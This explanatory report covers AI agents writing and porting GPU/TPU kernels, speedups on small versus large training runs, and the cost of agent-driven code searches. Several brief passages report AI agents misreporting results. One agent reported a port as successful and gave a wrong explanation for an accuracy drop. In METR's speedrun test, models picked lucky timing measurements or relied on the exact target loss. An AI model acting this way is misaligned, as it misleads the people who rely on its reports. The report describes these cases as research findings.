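An operator is a basic PyTorch operation, such as addition or a cosine, and it needs a kernel for every type of chip. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes an agent system that writes these kernels. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 operators just to prepare their data, and a single operator without a kernel can keep a whole model off a new chip or force Meta to prepare the data on separate servers. For one model on MTIA, using separate servers meant that 99% of requests finished within 97 milliseconds instead of 61.

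The system wrote Triton kernels for 160 operators on NVIDIA's H100, AMD's MI350 and the third version of MTIA, and all 480 kernels gave correct answers. The paper plots the search for six operators. The final kernels for four of them were faster than code from PyTorch's compiler, but the one for addition ran at only 0.70 times the speed of the compiled code.

Language models' training data contains little about MTIA because Meta has published few details of how to program it. Without this information, the models write Triton code meant for GPUs, which fails to compile or gives wrong results on MTIA. KernelEvolve therefore keeps a library of hardware documents and adds the relevant ones to each prompt. The same method should work for any new chip whose maker can supply good documentation.

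### Translating and tuning kernels

AMD's kernel language, HIP, closely resembles CUDA, and AMD supplies tools that automatically translate CUDA into HIP. The translated code usually works but may be slow. For example, NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's run them in groups of 64, so a kernel written for groups of 32 can leave half of each group idle. At Meta, agents compile the translated code, read the error messages and make changes until it builds. They also write substitutes for small CUDA libraries that AMD lacks.

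A Triton kernel needs no translation between NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, but its speed may not carry over. Red Hat's *From hand-tuned to generated* (2026) compares several ways of producing Triton kernels on four GPUs from two makers. The kernels gave correct answers in 850 of 852 test cases. On one consumer GPU, however, the fused matrix multiplication kernel produced by Helion, one of the methods, ran at 27 trillion operations per second, while the other methods' kernels exceeded 150 trillion. Kernels from two language-model tools were generally 20% to 50% slower at matrix multiplication than autotuned ones. Tuning can close such gaps, but Helion took 15 minutes or more to tune each kernel for each input size.

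HIP is harder for small models because little public HIP code exists to train on. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* describes training an open model with 14 billion parameters, first on synthetic examples and then by reinforcement learning on AMD's MI350X. On KernelBench's short sequences of operations, 13% of the model's kernels were correct after training on the examples, and 60% were correct after reinforcement learning. But no kernel was much faster than PyTorch, because the model mostly fused the quick steps around a convolution or matrix multiplication and left the slow step unchanged. On complete models, it often created new random parameters instead of using the existing ones, so its outputs could not match those of the original model. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) offers larger datasets of AMD kernels for training such models.

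Larger models write correct HIP code much more reliably. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested six combinations of agent and model on AMD's MI300X. Each agent started from a working kernel and had an hour to speed it up. All six combinations produced correct code on all 20 HIP tasks. The table shows the speedups from AMD's specialised agent GEAKv3 and Anthropic's Claude Code, both using Claude Opus 4.6.

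| Starting code | Tasks | GEAKv3, average | GEAKv3, median | Claude Code, average | Claude Code, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIP kernels | 20 | 9.04 | 3.03 | 6.08 | 3.05 |
| Triton kernels | 20 | 2.75 | 1.31 | 1.95 | 1.04 |
| Kernels inside the rocPRIM library | 4 | 1.20 | 1.17 | 1.15 | 1.11 |

The 9.04 comes from a few very large speedups. On a typical HIP task, GEAKv3 did no better than Claude Code. AMD attributes the smaller gains in the other rows to the quality of the starting code, since many of the Triton kernels were already well tuned and rocPRIM is a heavily optimized production library. Agents may therefore gain a lot when starting from a rough translation but will gain little when improving a mature library. Newer models would probably do better on all three.

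KernelEvolve's results for one kernel on five chips show a similar pattern. Meta compared the kernel, a one-dimensional convolution for a recommendation model, with PyTorch's ordinary version and with a common workaround that uses better-optimized library code.

| Chip | Speedup over ordinary PyTorch | Speedup over the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2.30 | 1.62 |
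| AMD MI300 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Meta MTIA v3 | 6.54 | 4.71 |

The gain was largest on MTIA, whose library was the least mature. Each row compares two programs on the same chip, so the speedups do not show that MTIA is faster than an H100. They also cannot serve as r in the capacity formula, which requires the running time of the same job on both chips. The kernel suited only the sizes Meta uses. On the H100, it ran at 0.49 times the workaround's speed for one much wider layer, so Meta's software switches back to the library in such cases.

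### Ten research projects on TPUs

Porting a whole project is harder than porting a kernel. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) used Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 to port ten small PyTorch projects from an NVIDIA L4, a small GPU, to a Google TPU. Eight ports either preserved the project's main result or, where the original code had already missed its published result, matched the GPU run. The agent needed between 3 and 11 attempts per project, and people had to step in 2.4 times on average. The median project used about $10 of tokens.

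Of the 70 attempts, 53 failed, and 26 of the failures produced no error message. The most common cause was how PyTorch/XLA, the usual software for running PyTorch on TPUs, collects operations and compiles them together. If the size of the data keeps changing, it may recompile repeatedly, which can make training tens of times slower. The agent detected some of these slowdowns and stopped the runs itself.

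It was much worse at noticing that a model was learning incorrectly. In one project, a library kept using out-of-date copies of the parameters, and the TPU's sigmoid function differed from the GPU's by 66% for extreme inputs. The program ran normally, and the faults were found only because the instructions required comparing the loss with the GPU's.

A port that works on one chip can also fail on four. One project used gradient clipping, which shrinks a correction to the parameters if its overall size exceeds a limit, in this case 1. The original program averaged the corrections over all 32 examples in a batch and then clipped the average. On four TPU chips, a library clipped each chip's correction before averaging the four.

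Clipping corrections before averaging them can give a different result from averaging first. Suppose a model has one parameter, the clipping limit is 1, and two chips calculate corrections of 3 and −1. Averaging first gives 1, which is within the limit. Clipping first reduces the 3 to 1, so the corrections average to 0 and the parameter doesn't change.

The model's accuracy was 86.54% on one TPU chip, but on four chips it fell from 86.53% to 84.89%. The agent still reported success. When the researchers asked about the gap, the agent attributed it to the TPU's low-precision multiplication, although the one-chip run had used the same precision. Sun and colleagues think the clipping order is a plausible cause, but they did not fix the order and retrain the model to confirm it.

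The choice of software changes the relative speed r even on the same chip. Training a GPT-2 model took 3.68 hours on the L4, 2.44 hours on the TPU with PyTorch/XLA, and 1.98 hours with TorchTPU, a newer alternative that Google and Meta released in October 2026. That makes r 1.51 with PyTorch/XLA and 1.86 with TorchTPU, though the two TPU runs also used different versions of PyTorch. Renting the TPU cost 41% more per hour than renting the L4, so the same money bought about a third more runs on the TPU with TorchTPU than on the L4. Among the nine projects that finished, a TPU run cost between 0.47 and 3.6 times as much as a GPU run. These ratios would be much lower against a large GPU such as the H100.

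### Training on AMD GPUs at Meta

*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from large production jobs. It describes moving the training of Meta's recommendation models, which predict which posts or advertisements a user will respond to, from NVIDIA's B200 to AMD's MI350X. With the same batch sizes on both chips, the MI350X processed between 82% and 130% as many examples per second as the B200 on ten production models, each using 8 to 128 GPUs. The geometric mean was 101%.

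The B200 code was a strong baseline because Meta's engineers had been tuning it for longer. The hardware comparison was less even because Meta air-cools its B200s and so limits them to 750 watts instead of the usual 1,000, while its MI350Xs get 1,000. B200s at full power would probably have been faster.

Specialists did much of the work. AMD's communication library was at first half as fast as NVIDIA's, partly because one protocol wrote 128 bytes at a time while AMD's cache works in 64-byte pieces. A 64-byte version doubled the speed of two common exchanges between GPUs and, together with other changes, brought the library to within 10% to 15% of NVIDIA's speed.

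Engineers also had to find good tile sizes for thousands of matrix shapes per model. Instead of timing each option, they wrote a program called Origami that estimates the time of a matrix multiplication as

time = ⌈tiles / processing units⌉ × (first load + steps × max(arithmetic, loading) + final store)

Running time depends first on the number of rounds the chip needs. Each unit works through its tile in steps, and the slower of loading and arithmetic limits its speed. Origami compares all the options in microseconds, and its choices reach 93% of the speed of exhaustively tuned kernels. This is useful for experiments because a job that will run only once gets a good setting without a tuning search. Moving Origami to another chip mostly means replacing constants such as cache size and bandwidth.

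Agents worked on the many custom kernels that only a few models use. An MI350X consists of eight smaller chips, which makes it slow when thousands of threads add to the same number in memory. One attention kernel did this in its backward pass and took twice as long as on the B200. An agent recognised the problem from a written guide and had the threads add up their results locally first. The kernel's time fell from 32 to 14 milliseconds, and the whole model trained 1.25 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken about 36% of the training time before the fix. Across dozens of kernels, more than 80% of the agents' attempts succeeded.

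AMD's MI350X has no hardware for TF32, a format that NVIDIA GPUs use to speed up 32-bit matrix multiplication, so it replaces each such multiplication with three in BF16. This largely explains why one model reached only 82% of its B200 speed. Across the ten models, matrix multiplication took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as on the B200, partly because AMD's library is less mature.

The MI350X has 1.6 times as much memory as the B200. During training, a program can save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them in the backward pass. For a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, the MI350X could keep all the intermediate results and processed 96.4 examples per second, compared with 71.5 on the B200. Keeping these results changes only the speed of training. Meta also used the extra memory for larger batches, which can change how a model learns, so a group should not increase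 the batch size in the middle of a series of ablations.

The results may not carry over to language models in general. Meta has trained some of these models on more than 2,000 MI350Xs but has not published a comparison with the B200. In a small test with a GPT-style model, kernels from PyTorch's compiler were still 30% slower on the MI350X.

### Why training is harder to port than inference

Meta began using AMD GPUs for inference in 2024, well before it used them for large-scale training. Porting inference requires only the forward pass, and engineers can check the port by comparing its answers with those of the original. Training also needs backward kernels, an optimizer and fast communication between many GPUs. Engineers can tune an inference program for one model that will run for months, but Zhang and colleagues point out that training involves far too many trial runs to tune each one.

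A training port also takes longer to validate, because small errors can build up over thousands of steps. Meta trains tens of models on both chips, and the training loss differs between the two chips by at most 0.3%. To reach this agreement, Meta had to check for hardware faults that change a number without crashing the program. Its software repeats a training step to see whether the result changes, then runs the same calculation on all the GPUs in a machine and removes the machine if any result differs.

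A fixed limit on the difference in loss is a poor test of whether training code has been moved correctly. In the TPU study, the agent had to stop if the losses in a short trial differed by more than 5%, or if the accuracy or loss trend did not match. These rules stopped seven attempts, only one of which had a real fault. In one false alarm, the TPU's loss was 7% lower than the GPU's. As with low-precision formats, a better limit comes from the variation between repeated runs. Even then, researchers should run both sides of a comparison on the same type of chip, because a 0.3% difference in loss can be as large as the effect they are looking for.

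A group can start by using the new chips for inference, either to run evaluations or to generate rollouts. But generating rollouts on a different type of chip widens the numerical gap between the generating and training copies of the model, so training needs a correction such as importance weighting.

For other chips, the evidence covers smaller parts of a port. Sun and colleagues cite agents that write and optimize single operators for Huawei's Ascend chips. Zhang and colleagues expect Meta's methods to extend to Amazon's Trainium, which has a suitable compiler and kernel language, but they did not test this.

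### A group with a quarter of its hours on a second chip

Suppose a group has 1,000 chip-days a month, 750 on NVIDIA GPUs and 250 on another type of chip. Its code runs only on the NVIDIA GPUs, so it can use only 750 of those chip-days. The table shows how usable capacity changes as the group ports its code.

| Stage | Relative speed (r) | Share of jobs that run correctly (q) | Capacity added | Total | Gain |
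|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the port | – | 0 | 0 | 750 | – |
| First working version | 0.6 | 0.5 | 75 | 825 | 10% |
| More operators and bug fixes | 0.6 | 0.8 | 120 | 870 | 16% |
| Tuned kernels | 0.9 | 0.8 | 180 | 930 | 24% |
| Equal to the NVIDIA GPUs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 250 | 1,000 | 33% |

To gain 24% without the second type of chip, the group would have to make all its NVIDIA jobs 1.24 times as fast. Improvements for one type of chip may not help on the other. A 1.1-fold speedup that works only on the NVIDIA GPUs would add 75 chip-days to the 930, while one that works on both would add 93.

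The formula assumes that both types of chip get the same mix of jobs. If the group can choose, it can get more work done by sending the second chips only jobs that work on them. With the first working version, those chips could then do 250 × 0.6 = 150 chip-days' worth of work instead of 75, for a total of 900, as long as at least a sixth of the group's work can run there. The group could also give each type of chip the jobs it runs relatively well, since the relative speeds of Meta's ten models ranged from 0.82 to 1.30.

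Validation uses some of the new capacity. If the group checks ten kinds of job by running each once on each chip, and a run takes 5 chip-days on an NVIDIA GPU, the checks use the equivalent of 100 NVIDIA chip-days. That is more than half of the 180 the tuned port adds in its first month.

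## Whether gains made for large runs help small experiments

The best-documented savings come from jobs that run for weeks on thousands of chips, or from software that serves millions of users. A typical research experiment, by contrast, may run for 20 minutes on one GPU, and the researcher may edit its code before running it again. Some savings from large runs barely help such an experiment. But performance engineers have usually paid little attention to small research programs, so these often contain waste that was removed from large runs long ago.

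### Where a small run spends its time

Every run has a startup time that doesn't depend on its length. The program loads its libraries, builds the model, opens the data and often compiles its code before the first training step. If this takes four minutes, it accounts for about 0.01% of a 30-day run but 20% of a 20-minute one.

Compiling also has to save more time during a run than it takes. Suppose it takes three minutes and makes the training steps 1.3 times as fast. A 13-minute run would still take 13 minutes (10 + 3), and any shorter run would become slower. A compiler can store its results for later runs, but an edit to the model may mean compiling the changed parts again.

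Small models also lose time between kernels. Suppose a training step uses 1,500 kernels and the CPU needs 5 microseconds to send each one to the GPU, or 7.5 milliseconds in total. If the kernels need only 4 milliseconds to run, the GPU is idle for almost half of the step. Faster kernels that need only 3 milliseconds would save no time, because the CPU would still take 7.5. In a much wider model with the same number of layers, the 1,500 kernels might need 400 milliseconds, and the CPU could easily stay ahead.

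The kernels may also hit a different limit in small models. On an H100, memory bandwidth limits the speed of a matrix multiplication that performs fewer than 295 operations per byte, and the tensor cores limit it above that. When a layer 8,192 numbers wide processes 16,384 tokens, its matrix multiplication performs about 3,300 operations per byte, so a kernel that keeps the tensor cores busier speeds it up. For a layer 512 numbers wide, the figure is about 250, so the same kernel doesn't help.

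A large training system may also load and prepare its data on separate machines, while a small experiment often does this on the CPU in the same machine as the GPU, which may not keep up with the GPU.

### One kernel gain in two runs

The following profiles are invented but plausible. The large run uses thousands of chips for a month, and the small one takes 20 minutes on a single GPU. Each row counts only the time an activity adds to the run.

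| Activity | Share of large run | Share of small run |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up and compilation | 1% | 20% |
| Waiting for data | 1% | 15% |
| Waiting for kernel instructions | 1% | 20% |
| Matrix multiplication | 50% | 20% |
| Other kernels | 27% | 15% |
| Communication between chips | 15% | 0% |
| Saving progress, testing and restarts | 5% | 10% |

Suppose AI agents make matrix multiplication 1.25 times as fast in both runs. By Amdahl's law, the large run becomes 1.11 times as fast and the small one only 1.04 times. Halving the communication time would make the large run 1.08 times as fast but would not speed up the small one.

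Other improvements help small runs much more than large ones. Making start-up and compilation four times as fast would allow 18% more small runs but less than 1% more large ones. Engineers can also remove most of the wait for kernel instructions with a CUDA graph, which records a sequence of kernels so that the processor can start them all with a single instruction. Removing the wait completely would allow 25% more small runs and 1% more large ones.

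Large-run improvements are also often built for particular inputs. In a PyTorch post, engineers describe attention kernels they wrote for the irregular input sizes in Meta's recommendation models. These and similar kernels for the rest of the model raised training throughput by more than 30%. With certain kinds of production traffic, the attention kernels were up to 3.5 times as fast as FlashAttention 4, a leading general-purpose kernel, in the forward pass and up to 1.6 times as fast in the backward pass. An experiment that pads all its inputs to one length would probably gain much less.

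Improvements to a shared library or compiler spread more easily, because every program that uses it gets them without extra work from the researcher. The gain still depends on how much of a program's running time the improvement affects.

### More waste in less-tuned code

Outside the largest laboratories, AI systems have sometimes sped up whole training programs far more than the 1% AlphaEvolve saved for Gemini. Klarna doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines. The data scientist who led the project builds models trained on billions of payment events (Google Cloud, *Rex Lin*). Klarna's engineers say that AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks (quoted in Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

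To double a program's speed, an improvement has to affect parts that took at least half of the running time. Gemini's kernel took about 5%, so speeding up that kernel alone could not have had a comparable effect. Klarna's engineers credit "deep architectural rewrites", so AlphaEvolve apparently changed the design of the model or pipeline as well as the low-level code. The new version also had to meet the strict reproducibility rules of a regulated financial company, which probably excluded some faster but less predictable methods.

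The Klarna case is indirect evidence about small experiments. The pipeline is large by Klarna's standards, and the account comes from Google, which sells AlphaEvolve, and one of its customers. The model's quality also improved, which makes the result more valuable to Klarna but harder to interpret as a pure speedup. If a rewrite changes the model, researchers can't assume their earlier comparisons still hold.

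A larger gain came from Schrödinger, a company that makes drug discovery software. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve made its machine-learned force fields, which predict the forces between atoms, about four times as fast in both training and use. For a speedup that large, the improved parts must have taken at least three quarters of the original time. Kernel engineers give specialized scientific models like these far less attention than they give ordinary language models, which may explain why there was so much to gain.

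Anthropic tests its own models on similar work. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, for a model released in 2025, includes a kernel task and a language-model training task among its AI research tests. By April 2026 the company was using tasks rated at more than 40 hours of human effort. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Claude Mythos Preview passed two of three such tasks, according to the model's system card (2026). These ratings describe how hard a task is for a person. They do not indicate how much chip time a laboratory would save, since that depends on how wasteful its own code is.

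### Karpathy's agent on nanochat

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tested an agent on code he had already tuned carefully. His open-source project nanochat trains small language models. Its leaderboard records how long eight GPUs take to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of language tests. His autoresearch program has an agent edit the training code, run a short experiment and keep the edit if the model predicts new text better.

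The agent tried its roughly 700 changes on a 12-layer model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), it found about 20 that helped, and these still worked when Karpathy combined them in a 24-layer model. They produced the reduction from 2.02 to 1.80 hours mentioned earlier, a 1.12x speedup. If all 20 contributed equally, each made training about 0.6% faster.

The agent selected changes that made the model learn more in a given time, whether or not each step ran faster. For a researcher who needs a model of a certain quality, such changes save chip time just as a faster kernel does. But changes to the learning process can also alter which new ideas look good, so a group that adopts them may have to repeat some of its older comparisons.

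Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a set of older methods that automatically search for good model designs and settings. Fortune (2026) explains that those methods mostly choose changes at random or by evolutionary search, while an agent can read research papers and form hypotheses. Karpathy replied that earlier methods such as neural architecture search, an automated search for better model designs, were much less powerful. A later round partly supports him. He told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and the time fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. Besides adjusting settings, the agent added new components to the model, which an ordinary tuner could have done only if someone had already listed them as options. But the agent drew on a project in which people had already done much of the work.

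### METR's test with a fine-tuning script

Researchers often start from untuned code, where the question is how much human time it takes to speed it up. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment on a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further on new data. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make the script run faster.

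Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. METR calls this a 1.8x speedup (8/4.4). The figure is a ratio of human working hours, not of the script's running times, so it cannot be used in Amdahl's law or converted into extra experiments.

The comparison is more useful for judging which scripts are worth improving. A faster kernel in a common library benefits thousands of people, so it can be worth months of a company's time. A fine-tuning script may have one user and be used for only a few weeks. If newer models cut the human work from eight hours to 4.4, researchers can justify speeding up more of these scripts.

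Random assignment makes it less likely that one group was more skilled, although chance differences can still matter in a pilot. Everyone used an AI model, so the result measures the difference between two models, not the benefit of having one. The result also comes from a single task. Another script might have obvious waste that people using either model would find within an hour, or so little waste that neither group would find much. METR published the result as a research note, which gets less review than its full research posts.

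### When a small-run trick fails at scale

Techniques that speed up small runs do not always work on large ones. A CUDA graph, for example, barely helps a huge model. Other changes help only because they fix a weakness in the starting code. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes attempts to speed up training of a small image classifier. Two earlier models improved on the baseline by about 23%, but most of that gain came from shortening a training schedule that was longer than it needed to be. A program that already has a good schedule would not get this saving.

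Fable, by contrast, beat the previous record by training on smaller images at first and larger ones later, which the earlier models had considered but never tried. This method could carry over to other image models, but not directly to a language model. Fable also used CUDA graphs, which help many kinds of small run, and combined parts of the optimizer into fewer kernels.

Some ideas from small runs also work in large ones. The Muon optimizer first appeared in the NanoGPT speedrun, and according to 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, developers later used it to train the much larger models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Researchers have continued to improve Muon, and mathematicians at the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute developed an algorithm called Polar Express as part of this work (Simons Foundation, *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient*, 2026).

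Testing a change at several sizes is a simple way to look for such ideas. The rules of the nanochat leaderboard require an improvement to work for models of different depths, so contestants cannot tune their code for just one size. The trend across sizes can be more informative than any single result. If a change saves 10% of the time on a small model, 6% on one twice as large and 3% on one four times as large, it will probably save very little on the final model. But even three sizes may not be enough, as the late failures in low-precision training show.

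The value of a trick that works only on small models depends on how much of the chip time those models use. In the earlier scaling series of four runs, the two smallest use about 6% of the total. Making both 1.5 times as fast would let the group run only 2% more complete series. If the group spent all its time on runs of that size, it could do 50% more runs.

### How a fast script limits what researchers can change

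Optimization can also make code harder to experiment with. In an ordinary PyTorch program, a researcher can replace one operation by editing a line. A fused kernel combines several operations, so changing one may mean rewriting the whole kernel. An ordinary CUDA graph replays the same operations on inputs of the same size, so it is hard to use in an experiment that changes the length of its texts or skips some layers.

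Researchers can go back to the original code for experiments that the optimized version does not support, but this reduces the overall speedup. Suppose a step takes 160 milliseconds in the original code and 100 in the optimized version, a speedup of 1.6 times. If 40% of experiments change something inside the fused kernels and have to use the original code, the average step takes 124 milliseconds and the overall speedup falls to 1.29 times.

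Mixing fast and slow code can also make comparisons unfair. Suppose every experiment runs for five minutes, and the group keeps the model with the lowest loss. The standard design completes 3,000 steps with the fast kernels, while a new design that needs the original code completes only 1,875. The group may reject the new design even if it learns more from each step and would run just as fast with its own optimized kernel. Comparing the models after the same number of steps removes this disadvantage, but it can make a design that will always be slower look better than it is. Researchers therefore need to record both the loss at each step and the time each step takes.

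The nanochat project limits these problems by accepting only clean, readable code that does not make the program much longer. This rule may exclude some of the fastest kernels, but researchers can still modify the program.

An agent could also write a fast version of each promising variant. Dmitrii Batkovich of JetBrains, which makes programming tools, says in the Google Cloud announcement that AlphaEvolve lets his team routinely test optimizations that once took too long to explore. An agent could similarly write a fast kernel for a new attention formula, starting from the researcher's slow version and using it as the reference. But each new kernel would need its own correctness tests, and the researcher might soon abandon the idea.

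## What the search costs and when it pays back

A search for faster code uses chip time as well as saving it. Serving chips generate the agent's tokens, and each candidate it tests occupies an accelerator that could be running an experiment. People then have to review the result. A speedup adds to effective experiment capacity only if it saves more than the search and review use.

### The payback rule

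Let C be the cost of the compute that the old code would use between the day a new version takes over and the day something else replaces that version. Let g be the share of this compute that the new version saves. The search pays if

gC > T + E + H

where T is the cost of tokens, E the cost of test runs and H the cost of human review. If the search might fail, g has to be the average saving, with failures counted as zero.

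The following example applies the rule to a production code path that will use $10 million of compute and a research script that will use $5,000. The search costs are invented, with review priced at $150 an hour. In both cases, one kernel takes 20% of the running time. The agent makes it 1.5 times as fast, which saves 6.7% of the compute.

| | $10 million path | $5,000 path |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $20,000 | $25 |
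| Test runs | $50,000 | $25 |
| Human review | $30,000 | $150 |
| Total cost | $100,000 | $200 |
| Saving needed to break even | 1% | 4% |
| Value of a 6.7% saving | $667,000 | $333 |
| Net gain | $567,000 | $133 |

On the large path, even an expensive search would pay on average if it succeeded only one time in six. The search on the small path has almost no margin and would lose $167 if the review took three hours instead of one. Either search could lose money if the code were replaced early. If a redesign replaced the large path's code after a tenth of the expected use, the saving would be worth only $67,000.

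The rule values chip time at its rental price. A group that can't get more chips may value an hour of chip time more highly, and may sensibly spend engineers' time on a search that loses money when calculated at the rental price.

### Measured payback points

In its February 2025 work on KernelBench, METR estimated that optimizing a task with OpenAI's o3-mini paid for itself after an average of 27 hours of H100 time. The model made the average task 1.81 times as fast, which cuts running time by 45%, so 27 hours of use would save about 12 hours. The baseline was plain PyTorch code, and the costs included tokens and test runs but not review by an engineer.

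Tokens for a kernel search are still cheap. *KernelFoundry* (2026) puts the token cost of a search through 160 candidate kernels at $5.74 with o3-mini and $17.34 with GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $24 for the same number of tokens at the November 2026 list prices in *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?* (2026), though a newer model may use more.

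Some searches can never save as much energy as they use. *Green Code or Costly Code?* (2026) measured the energy that language models used to optimize solutions to programming problems. In 42 of 44 configurations, the resulting code did not use less energy on average than the standard solution, so no number of runs could recover the energy spent on optimization. The other two needed about 3.4 million and 64 million runs per problem to break even. Many of the models were small, and the test did not involve GPU kernels, but the results are a reason to measure g before multiplying it by a large C.

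### How long to keep searching

A search that has paid for itself may still waste money if it continues, because later attempts usually find less. In the CompoundingKernel project, Qu and colleagues found that the first 2% of candidates produced 81% of the total improvement in the benchmark score. That figure exaggerates the slowdown, since the score barely moves near the top. Each further round of searching, like the search as a whole, should save more than it costs. Suppose the first $100 of searching saves 8% and the next $4,900 saves another 2%. The second stage saves $200,000 on the $10 million path but only $100 on the $5,000 one.

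The kernel's share of the running time matters just as much. When *Kernel Forge* (2026) gave every operation the same search depth, the deepest setting raised costs sharply, yet several of the largest speedups were for operations that took little time. The operations that took the most time often already used vendor libraries, which the agent could not beat. *Kernel Forge* recommends dividing the search budget according to each operation's share of running time and the strength of its existing code.

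Better search methods also reduce the compute needed. *CliffCompaction* (2026) describes a coding agent that reached a 1.60x speedup on KernelBench after writing 13 kernels, while a specialised search system needed 100. The count leaves out turns in which the agent only explored, so the saving in tokens may be smaller. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested several search programs in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* and found that none was reliably best, but that early progress predicted the final result. With the same total budget, they got better results by starting several searches, stopping the weak ones and giving their compute to the rest than by picking one program at random.

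### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that puts tokens, experiments and human labour on one scale. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it makes as much progress on a problem as a human would with the same money. The agent outperforms the human below that budget and falls behind above it.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, where a model has to be trained to a fixed loss on eight H100s. Six AI agents, each running a different model, started from record 78, set in March 2026, which took 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use four H100 nodes (32 GPUs) and spend up to $10,000 on tokens and GPU time over five days. The agents could run their code as often as they liked, but a protected program controlled the clock and checked the loss.

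To estimate what human progress costs, METR interviewed two contributors who together held 25 of the 82 records. They recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that added up to a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record, and scaled its estimates up because they were lower than the contributors' own. The combined figure was about 16 hours per 1%, which comes to $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500. The estimate leaves out the contributors' GPU bills, which were small, and the work of outside researchers whose ideas they borrowed.

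GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their final code. Both models had selected lucky measurements, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The two best were Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster.

Opus 4.8's run went well past the $3,300 horizon, which is not the amount the agent saved. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have saved about 4%. By the payback rule, spending $10,000 to save 1.5% pays off only if the code will use more than about $670,000 of compute.

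The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best models' contributions good enough to merge, though these accounted for only 50% to 60% of the speedup. He liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data loader, which came from studying the timing of training steps. He rejected changes that relied on the exact target loss, such as freezing part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of it. Most of the other contributions adjusted settings, which he thought less useful for other models.

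Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, because the agents always had 32 GPUs available and ran many experiments. But cheaper experiments would not raise the horizon much, because an agent that stops at 1.5% matches at most $3,750 of human work at METR's rate, even if it spends nothing.

The assumed cost of human progress matters far more:

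| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR lists other limits. The speedrun uses a tiny model compared with a frontier model, and its clear target and quick feedback probably suit agents better than most research does. The starting code already contained some AI-written improvements, which left less for the next agent to find. A developer may also have trained its model on the speedrun. METR discarded earlier runs that started from a much older record because the models had memorized later human improvements.

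The study also tested agents without human help, whereas a researcher would normally suggest ideas and stop unpromising experiments. METR's later trial with a fine-tuning script involved people but had no group working without AI, so it doesn't give a horizon for teams of people and AI.

Newer models do better on related work. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. The baseline took 3,290 steps and the human record took 2,600. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of that gap, Opus 4.8 closed 39%, and Fable 5 closed 82% with 811 experiments over 8.7 days. Prime Intellect sells computing power, and its agents were catching up with a human record, whereas METR's were trying to improve on one. But the difference between models is large, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,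 2026) describes fast progress more generally. So the July horizons are probably too low for December's best models.

### The apple-picking model

If $1,000 spent on an agent buys more than $1,000 spent on a person, it might seem best to keep running the agent. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this fails. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A human can reach all of them, while an agent picks faster but reaches only the lower branches. The share of apples left is

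λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and finds them at ten times the human rate per dollar (r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1 per $1,000).

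| Spent | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by a human alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $3,400 | 29% | 29% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The agent's second $1,000 adds only 7 percentage points, because most of the easy improvements have already been made. The expenditure horizon is $3,400, where the two columns meet. But the best plan switches to humans earlier, after about $1,350 in this example, when another dollar buys as much progress from humans as from the agent. A better model raises λ, which gives a one-time jump in progress before the agent runs out of easy improvements again.

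METR had seen this pattern in RE-Bench, an earlier set of AI research tasks. Agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. The humans were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32.

Fable 5's speedrun result fits the model less well. Fable 5 saved 280 steps in its first day and another 284 over the following week, so its progress had slowed but not stopped. How far an agent gets may depend on how long it runs and how well its search program works.

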